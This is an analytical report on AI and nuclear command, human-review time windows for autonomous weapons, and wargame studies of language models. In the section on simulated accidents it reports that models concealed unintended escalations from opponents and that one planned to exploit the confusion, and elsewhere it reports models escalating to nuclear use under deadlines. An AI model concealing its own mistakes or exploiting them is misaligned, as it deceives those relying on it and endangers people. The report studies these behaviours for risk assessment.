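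The United States had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, which it developed from 1961 in case leaders lost other means of communication (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). It did not connect the rockets to a system that transferred authority automatically.

In 2019, the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system based on artificial intelligence. They argued that stealthy and hypersonic missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. Blair expected American sensors to miss stealth cruise missiles, which gives this argument some support. But a system that waits for explosions does not need to detect missiles in flight, and a system that acts earlier would have as much trouble detecting them as a person would.

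Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials, discussed the question on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which concludes that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. The United States has less to gain from one because it has submarines at sea and airborne command posts that can send them orders. Giving a computer authority to launch would add a risk of false activation in order to solve a problem that these forces already mostly solve. (Whether an automated threat would frighten an enemy more is a separate matter, which researchers have studied in surveys.)

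Other countries can influence how often Russia switches Perimeter on. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), Barrett recommended that the United States try to make activation less likely and avoid weapons that seem intended to disrupt Russian command systems. A weapon that threatened Moscow's communications could prompt Russian leaders to activate Perimeter, and could then cut the communications that were keeping it from proceeding to a launch.

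### How AI could change the time available

AI could give leaders more time by checking warnings faster. Saltini and colleagues expect that programs combining data from many sensors will reduce false alarms and confirm real attacks sooner. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to human authority.

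In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, accepts that AI could improve early warning. But he argues that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

In Blair's timetable, the minutes AI saves could give the president longer to decide or simply bring the deadline forward, depending on what the procedures require. Warning teams have three minutes to make their first assessment, and officers then take up to five minutes to contact the president and advisers. If software cut each step by two minutes, the president could have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. But if officers asked for a decision four minutes earlier, the president would still have only seven minutes, and the deadline would move from minute 17 to minute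 13. The radars might not have detected anything by then, and software cannot change when a missile rises above a radar's horizon.

AI could also make satellite and radar warnings less independent. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a false alarm in one is unlikely to appear in the other. If one AI model interprets both, a single fault could produce matching false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, officers discovered the errors because they could check the sensors directly instead of relying on the faulty computers. If an AI model combined the data, officers would still need direct access to the sensors and enough training to interpret the data themselves.

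Shanahan's main concern is AI outside the nuclear command system. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and a mistake in the summary could reach a briefing for the president. Nobody at the briefing would know that AI had contributed to it. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little time, and leaders would know what to check.

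Language models have become far more capable since 2025, when Shanahan called them too brittle for this work, but nuclear warning is still unusually difficult for them. Developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to test on, and an enemy could use faked video or data to mislead the models that analysts rely on. Using AI agents, which can act across several computer systems without step-by-step instructions, would add the risk that an agent changes something it was only supposed to read.

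It is unclear how far the nuclear powers have integrated AI into nuclear command. Shanahan found no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was already under way in the United States. These views differ less than they seem to, because most of the American systems involved serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An AI tool that the Pentagon buys for conventional war may therefore affect nuclear decisions even if no one chose to use it for that purpose.

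AI might also weaken the best argument for waiting by helping a country track enemy submarines reliably. The submarines' owner could then no longer count on them to survive an attack. Shanahan warns that this could increase the incentive to strike first. No country is known to be able to track submarines this well, and an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at about the same time.

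### Promises to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in a non-binding statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, though their paper did not mention AI. Shanahan notes that an early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI also included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

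In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state voted for it, and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. The resolution shows what many other countries want, but it does not bind the nuclear-armed states that would have to carry it out.

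These promises of human control mostly concern the order to launch. They would rule out a machine that launches by itself, which is valuable, but they do not guarantee that the person deciding has reliable information or time to question it. A president with seven minutes to decide and a briefing that depends on AI would still count as in control. The promises are also hard to verify, because inspectors cannot see from outside what a computer is allowed to do.

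In a law passed in December 2021, the US Congress ordered an independent "fail-safe" review of how to protect nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems against mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged the other nuclear powers to conduct their own. Each country can do this without revealing secrets or waiting for an agreement, but outsiders then have little way of knowing how thorough the review was.

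Before the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, officials discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Russia was cautious about formal restrictions. The final text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing about AI. In it, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

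They set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, but did not say what they would be. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration included no steps for managing nuclear risks. The article also reports a possible shift by China, because Xi's statement did not repeat the country's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals.

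The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. The council also proposes that China open a centre, staffed around the clock, to exchange urgent messages with the existing US and Russian centres. Neither step would require any country to lower its readiness or reveal how it uses AI. The centre would have to pass each launch notice on to its country's radar crews, which Russia failed to do in 1995 when Norway gave notice of a rocket launch.

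## Experiments on people who supervise or face automated weapons

Researchers have tested how well students, drivers and military cadets catch a computer's mistakes under time pressure, but they have rarely tested crews with real weapons. The experiments suggest that people can react to an obvious danger within a few seconds, but often need longer to work out that a computer has picked the wrong target. Surveys about nuclear threats have also found a reason a government might want to remove the human check.

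### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose a computer picks the wrong target in 1 of every 100 engagements, and a person with five seconds to look catches half of those mistakes. In 1,000 engagements, the person's check prevents five mistaken shots. If a mistaken shot is as bad as letting an attack through, the check is worthwhile as long as the delay lets through fewer than five extra attacks. If a mistaken shot is ten times as bad, the limit rises to 50.

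The person may also refuse to fire at real threats. If that happens with 2% of the computer's 990 correct choices, the check blocks about 20 correct shots to prevent five wrong ones. If each blocked correct shot causes as much loss as each wrong shot, the check would do more harm than good even if it took no time. Extra seconds are therefore worth having only if they help the person better distinguish the computer's mistakes from its correct choices.

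### Approving a shot or vetoing it

Whether a person must approve each shot or can only veto it matters most when that person runs out of time. Suppose a computer proposes 100 targets, 90 of them enemy missiles and 10 of them friendly aircraft. The operator's judgments are always correct but sometimes come too late.

| Checks finished in time | If the weapon waits for approval | If the weapon fires unless vetoed |
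|---|---|---|
| 60% | It fires at 54 missiles and no friendly aircraft | It fires at 90 missiles and 4 friendly aircraft |
| 90% | It fires at 81 missiles and no friendly aircraft | It fires at 90 missiles and 1 friendly aircraft |

A slow operator lets missiles through if the weapon needs approval to fire, and lets it shoot down friendly aircraft if it fires unless vetoed. Giving the operator more time helps prevent both errors.

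Military writers call the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, favours consent because it keeps the operator actively engaged, but makes an exception for when almost no time remains.

Experiments have produced less evidence on this choice than its importance would suggest. The engineer Mary Cummings worked on tests of a simple decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the tests showed a potential for automation bias. But a Tomahawk can fly more than 1,000 miles, so its controllers usually have much longer to decide than a crew under missile attack.

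Cummings also worked with Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues on an experiment, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, in which people matched missiles to missions and the time requirements changed towards the end. They hypothesized that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. If so, a shorter window would give operators less time to check the automation and also make them less inclined to check it.

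### How often people accept bad advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They had a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer.

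In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time and cadets 3.9% of the time. Those figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

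The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training works. During practice, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways and were surveyed three years apart. The paper suggests that the cadets' education about AI may have helped, but its analysis found no significant link between a person's knowledge and experience of AI and the tendency to follow bad advice.

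The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include people who were right the first time and had nothing to change. The paper counts people as rejecting advice if they did not change their answer, and says it included only rounds in which the AI had contradicted them. But it counts 516 rounds, nearly as many as the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with advice in four rounds out of nine). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

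Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public reacted almost equally to both descriptions. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. With a real weapon, accurate information about testing would be useful, and operators could learn it long before an attack.

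More accurate systems can make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a computer makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 engagements and its operator catches 30. A better computer makes only 10, but its operator trusts it more and catches only 2. Uncaught mistakes fall from 20 to 8, so the better computer is still worth having, but the human check now contributes very little.

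An operator may also fail to notice what the computer has left out, which the cadet experiment did not test. War on the Rocks (2026) describes military exercises in which automated systems for ranking targets drew strikes towards decoys while real threats moved freely. One side reportedly lost about half its forces. Public details are limited, but the danger is plausible. An operator who sees only the computer's list can reject a decoy, but more time to study the list will not reveal a threat that isn't on it.

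### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a law that would guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defences that could not function with any delay.

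The group calls five seconds a conservative minimum. It says people need at least about three seconds to build even minimally effective awareness of a situation, and gain little from waiting beyond about seven. It says operators would also need training, good displays and commanders who encourage them to question the computer. The group cites Cummings, who warned against high levels of automation in military command because decision aids cannot be perfectly reliable.

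The group cites two studies for these figures. A 2011 Canadian defence report by David Bryant and David Smith compared two kinds of equipment for telling friend from foe. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a laboratory study of people watching animated traffic. The numbers three and seven both appear in that paper, but not as general limits on human judgement.

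Lu and colleagues studied how quickly the driver of an automated car could understand the traffic before taking back control. They showed 34 people 24 videos of a three-lane motorway, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was travelling faster or slower than their own.

The three-second minimum comes from a pilot study in which seven people watched traffic videos and pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. In the main experiment, however, people's ratings of whether they had enough time had no significant relationship with their accuracy.

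The main experiment gives the lower figure a little support. People remembered the cars' lanes better after three seconds of video than after one, and longer videos did not improve their memory further. But remembering a car's lane is much easier than working out what the car will do next.

The seven-second figure has better support, but it also depends on the task. People stopped getting better at remembering the number of cars after about seven seconds and at placing them after about 12, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, later described seven seconds as roughly the time a distracted driver needs to regain awareness.

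Other driving studies measured different tasks and found very different times. MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment on how quickly people spot and react to a danger after a single glance. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency (Claims Journal, 2017).

| Task | Time needed | Source |
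|---|---|---|
| Spot and react to a road hazard | 0.39 to 0.6 seconds | MIT CSAIL |
| Remember how many cars are nearby | Little improvement after 7 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Remember where the cars are | Little improvement after 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Judge the cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Take over from an automated car | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds | Claims Journal |

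A supervisor can press a stop button within a second of seeing an obvious fault, such as a gun turning towards its own ship. Judging whether an unknown aircraft is attacking takes longer. Response times also vary between people. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton advises designers to accommodate the full range of times instead of the average. A time limit based on the average could be too short for about half of the people using it.

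### Whether driving times apply to weapons

Lu and colleagues said they could not recommend one lead time for all drivers, because the time needed depended strongly on how complex the motorway traffic was. A single lead time is therefore unlikely to work for every weapon.

People supervising weapons might need less time than drivers because they train on the same display for months, and it can show an aircraft's speed as a number, so they do not have to judge it by eye. But they might need more time than the participants did. The participants were young, mostly men from an engineering university, and knew a question would follow each video. Lu and colleagues warned that their results might underestimate how long real drivers need. A weapon's supervisor may also have spent hours watching a quiet screen, and the enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors.

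The biggest difference between drivers and weapons crews is that a driver can learn almost everything by looking at the road, while a crew may need to ask a headquarters whether a friendly aircraft is missing from its screen. Looking at the screen for longer won't help, and neither training nor allowing a fixed number of seconds to respond can remove this problem.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds before a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry was right, a five-second rule would have changed nothing, because the crew had enough time but too little information.

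A five-second countdown with a clear warning might have saved the Navy F-18 that a Patriot battery shot down ten days later, because the officer in charge could have learned that the battery was about to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode to stop ballistic missiles, so the proposed law might well have exempted it.

### Which weapons the rule would slow down

The exemption for time-critical defences is sensible. A compulsory five-second wait could have sunk USS Gravely, because its Phalanx gun had only five or six seconds left. War on the Rocks also accepts that machines may need to act faster than people against missiles and swarms of drones. However, the exemption covers many of the weapons for which five seconds would make a real difference.

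The rule would still cover many weapons that search for targets on land or at sea. A drone that can circle for two hours loses almost nothing by waiting five seconds. In many cases it could also wait two minutes with little loss, which would give the operator time to look at other evidence. A legal minimum of five seconds might even encourage designers to treat five seconds as enough.

If a drone loses contact with its operator, nobody can use the five-second window, so the law would in effect ban the drone from attacking unless a commander had waived the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards lost communications as the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also warns that people cannot stop a mistaken attack once contact is lost. The rule's effect on these drones would depend on how freely commanders used waivers, not on the length of the window.

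The proposal also needs to specify whether the weapon may fire when the time runs out. It calls the result "semi-autonomous", which normally means that the weapon waits for approval. But a decision window before an autonomous attack could also be a countdown that ends with the weapon firing unless someone stops it. If the operator is slow to respond, the weapon holds fire in the first case and fires in the second, as the earlier example showed.

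Several countdowns should also not run at once for the same person. If one operator supervises ten drones that all find targets at the same moment, a five-second countdown for each drone leaves the operator half a second per target. The law could instead require five seconds of one person's undivided attention for each decision, though that would limit how many drones the person could supervise.

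Even so, the rule could do some good. A military that wanted to remove people from a decision would have to justify it, and Congress would learn how often commanders used waivers. Those benefits come from making human approval the default, so they would remain whether the minimum were three seconds or thirty.

### A nuclear decision in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt created The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts the participant in the place of a president facing a nuclear attack. After a warning of incoming missiles, the participant has 15 minutes to choose between retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 million to 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

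Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and with policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They carried out one experiment and two controlled observations. In a seminar announcement from the program, they said the results cast doubt on whether any president would respond as rationally as US nuclear policy assumes.

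The announcement gives no figures to support this conclusion, so it is unclear how many participants chose to retaliate, or whether more time would have changed their minds. The Princeton programme had expected results in 2024. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive, with release delayed until December 2025. The archive's entry lists no related publication.

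The options presented to a decision-maker may matter as much as the time available to choose. According to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people in experiments choose "no launch" when it is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. Ordinary participants may be more easily swayed than a president with experienced advisers. Still, putting "no launch" on every list would take no time, and an AI system that drafts the lists could include it automatically.

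### Why an automated threat can be more convincing

A human check is a safeguard, but it slows the response. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, it can also make a threat less believable. If Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons against NATO, NATO might not believe the threat, because NATO could retaliate and Russia's leader would therefore have a strong reason to back out at the last moment. An automated system would carry out the threat unless someone had programmed it to back out.

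*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find an automated threat more convincing. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, so participants had little reason to think the system was a bluff.

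| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Significantly lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Significantly higher with automation | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

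In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying it, depending on the version. The second survey removed the blunt statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which may explain why the automated threat's effect on people's willingness to back down was less clear.

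The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they thought a launch was equally likely in both versions but were less willing to risk it when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates for the computer, and that some may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Each politician read both versions, which makes a small sample more informative but may have revealed what the researchers were comparing.

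Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. This fairly summarizes the first survey, but in each of the others only one of the two effects was significant. The surveys also asked about an imaginary crisis. They are reasonable evidence that automation could help a threat succeed, but weak evidence of how often it would.

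Automation makes a threat more believable by removing the chance to reconsider, but this also makes errors more dangerous. Suppose that if the enemy defied a threat, a leader would carry it out 5% of the time and a machine 90% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of sensors reporting a false attack during the crisis. If the leader would launch on 1% of such reports and the machine on 90%, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.02% with the leader and 1.8% with the machine. The machine is then 18 times as likely as the leader to carry out the threat when the enemy defies it, and 90 times as likely to launch on a false alarm.

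A more successful threat can therefore still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose NATO would defy the human leader 60% of the time and, in line with the politicians' answers, the machine 51% of the time. On the same figures, automation raises the overall chance of a nuclear launch from about 3% to about 47%. It would lower that chance only if NATO defied the machine less than about 1.4% of the time, and nothing in the surveys suggests an effect nearly that large.

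Members of the public seemed to recognise part of this danger. In the first survey, they put the chance of a mistaken launch about 13 percentage points higher with automation, although the politicians' estimates did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could itself persuade a country to back down. That makes sense if backing down leads the other side to switch the system off. If the system stays on, the country remains at risk after giving in, and may decide to attack the system instead.

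Keeping a secret override might not give a leader the benefit of an automated threat without the danger. An enemy that suspects an override has less reason to believe the threat, and one that doesn't suspect it may still defy the threat for other reasons. The override would also work only if someone recognised a false alarm before launch, because nuclear missiles generally cannot be called back. The Soviet Perimeter system avoided part of this problem by waiting for nuclear explosions and apparently leaving the final decision to officers. A system that launched at the first report of an approaching aircraft would have neither safeguard.

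## Simulations that put AI models under deadlines

A deadline can affect an AI model in two ways. Telling the model that time is running out may change what it chooses, and a real time limit may expire before it has chosen anything. Wargames with language models test only the first effect. Evidence on the second comes from video games and other timed tasks. Operating a ship's gun has more in common with these tasks than with acting as president in a simulation.

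In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-4, tended to escalate simulated conflicts, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China wargame. Neither result is strong evidence about newer models.

### A nuclear crisis with a last turn

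In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value that the models could not see. The first actual use of a nuclear weapon was worth 450, and all-out nuclear war was worth 1,000.

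The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
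| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

(The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.)

GPT-5.2 won more often with a deadline because it escalated much further. In a typical open-ended game, its most extreme action was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, which scores 175 on the escalation scale. With a deadline, the median score for its most extreme action rose to 900, between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. Counting games against itself, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games.

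A deadline made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as Claude and Gemini, which changed little. The average value of GPT-5.2's actions rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn of a contest for mineral deposits. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. In another, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games could have misread its restraint in the same way.

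Part of this behaviour comes from the way the games end. A player that is losing on the last turn gains nothing by waiting and, unlike a real president, will not have to face the enemy's response.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, both models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy their government. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to those stakes as well as to the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two. Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which no deadline was enforced and GPT-5.2 held back. That would be a better comparison, but the list of the 21 games includes no such rounds.

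The sample is also small. If Claude's eight wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, they would have split this unevenly about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's six wins. The two results are not independent, because six of the games were between these two models. The change in GPT-5.2's escalation is more convincing than the change in win rates, because it was large and appeared in every deadline game.

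### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even if it only announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more violent. The program notified only the model whose move it had changed, so the move looked deliberate to the opponent.

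Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none told it. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 described a "madman" window in which its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Opposing models treated accidents as evidence of aggression or dishonesty.

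Governments can be slow to admit accidents, as India was with its stray missile in 2022. Engineers could program a weapon to report an unintended launch automatically. This would not slow the weapon down, but an enemy might not believe the report.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, but the program changed both choices to attacks on cities. In the third game, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4. Payne explains this, although some of the paper's footnotes wrongly list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

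*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only make a move more violent and that Payne's totals for each model include the results of these accidents. The objection is fair, because the paper's table records all-out war in 14% of GPT-5.2's games even though the model never chose it.

The accidents illustrate why a high readiness state is dangerous. If a model had only announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even an accident that escalated its move by three steps led only to a threat. After a final warning, any accident meant all-out war. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% and all three sizes are equally likely. A model that gives a final warning has a 10% chance of starting all-out war by accident on the same turn. A model that chooses a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps short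 of all-out war, has about a 3% chance.

### How much the answer depends on the question

Payne ran a few long games, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models 9,514 short multiple-choice questions, five times each. Two experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios behind the questions. About half of these concern a crisis in which a country can do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

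In these crises, the models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of those answers were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons more than 2% of the time. Averaged across the models, the rate of choosing either option was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when added sentences described the country's survival as at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option.

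The benchmark did not test deadlines, so it neither supports nor contradicts Payne's main result. It does show that a single answer is unreliable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks once would not see this disagreement, but running the question five times in parallel would reveal it with little added delay. Agreement would be much less informative, since all five answers could share the same mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

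In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the question. Nine models each advised a country in the final round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The country had already armed its nuclear weapons, its leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

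When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When launching was the only way to win, the language made little difference, with launches in 97% of runs in English and 90% in Japanese. Five other models launched most of the time in every language.

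The language in which the model reasoned seems to have mattered most. In the scenario where its side was already winning, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese about an English prompt produced launches in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when it was told to reason in English. Without any instruction about language, the English rate had been 40%, so a sentence that merely asked for careful analysis in English more than doubled it. (A Claude model had translated the prompts, which could have affected the Japanese results, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese in one scenario.)

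Zero launches in 30 runs is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a model with a true launch rate of almost 10% would produce that result about one time in 20.

In one case, Sonnet launched even though its side was winning, and explained that it did so partly because the weapons were already armed, which made the option available "at zero additional cost". Touchent did not test whether models launch less often when they still have to arm the weapon. Such an experiment would be very useful for choosing a default readiness state.

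GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% of answers in crises |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one in a question. But a difference this large means GPT-5.2 has no single rate of nuclear use that a buyer could look up.

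### Games that reward winning

Payne's and Touchent's games both rewarded escalation, which may explain much of what the models did. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

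League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell why their results differed from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the way players choose their moves. These runs would be cheap and could include a version with a deadline.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' behaviour comes from their training data, because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. They also argue that games between language models show how the models behave, not how human leaders would. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds that Payne's results offer limited insight into real escalation.

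Both explanations could be right. A weapon's owner can change the goal more easily than the training data. An air-defence system that scores points only for destroying missiles has an incentive to fire at anything doubtful. Deducting points for hitting friendly aircraft would give it a reason to wait, but setting the penalty requires deciding how bad each mistake would be.

### A deadline in a prompt and a real clock

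Payne set each deadline as a number of turns and did not limit how long the models could reason about each move. A weapon's controller would have limited time to decide.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) slowed the environment down to measure how much having to think in real time hurts a model's performance. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, attempted 100 of the paper's hardest real-time tasks.

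| Speed of the environment | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

A test that paused for the model would therefore have made it look about eight times as capable as it was at normal speed. Reducing the model's reasoning did not help, as it passed 8% at the low setting. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) makes the same criticism of game tests that pause, and notes that in a live game the previous command stays in force while the model thinks. A gun that worked this way, if last commanded to fire, would keep firing until the model finished thinking.

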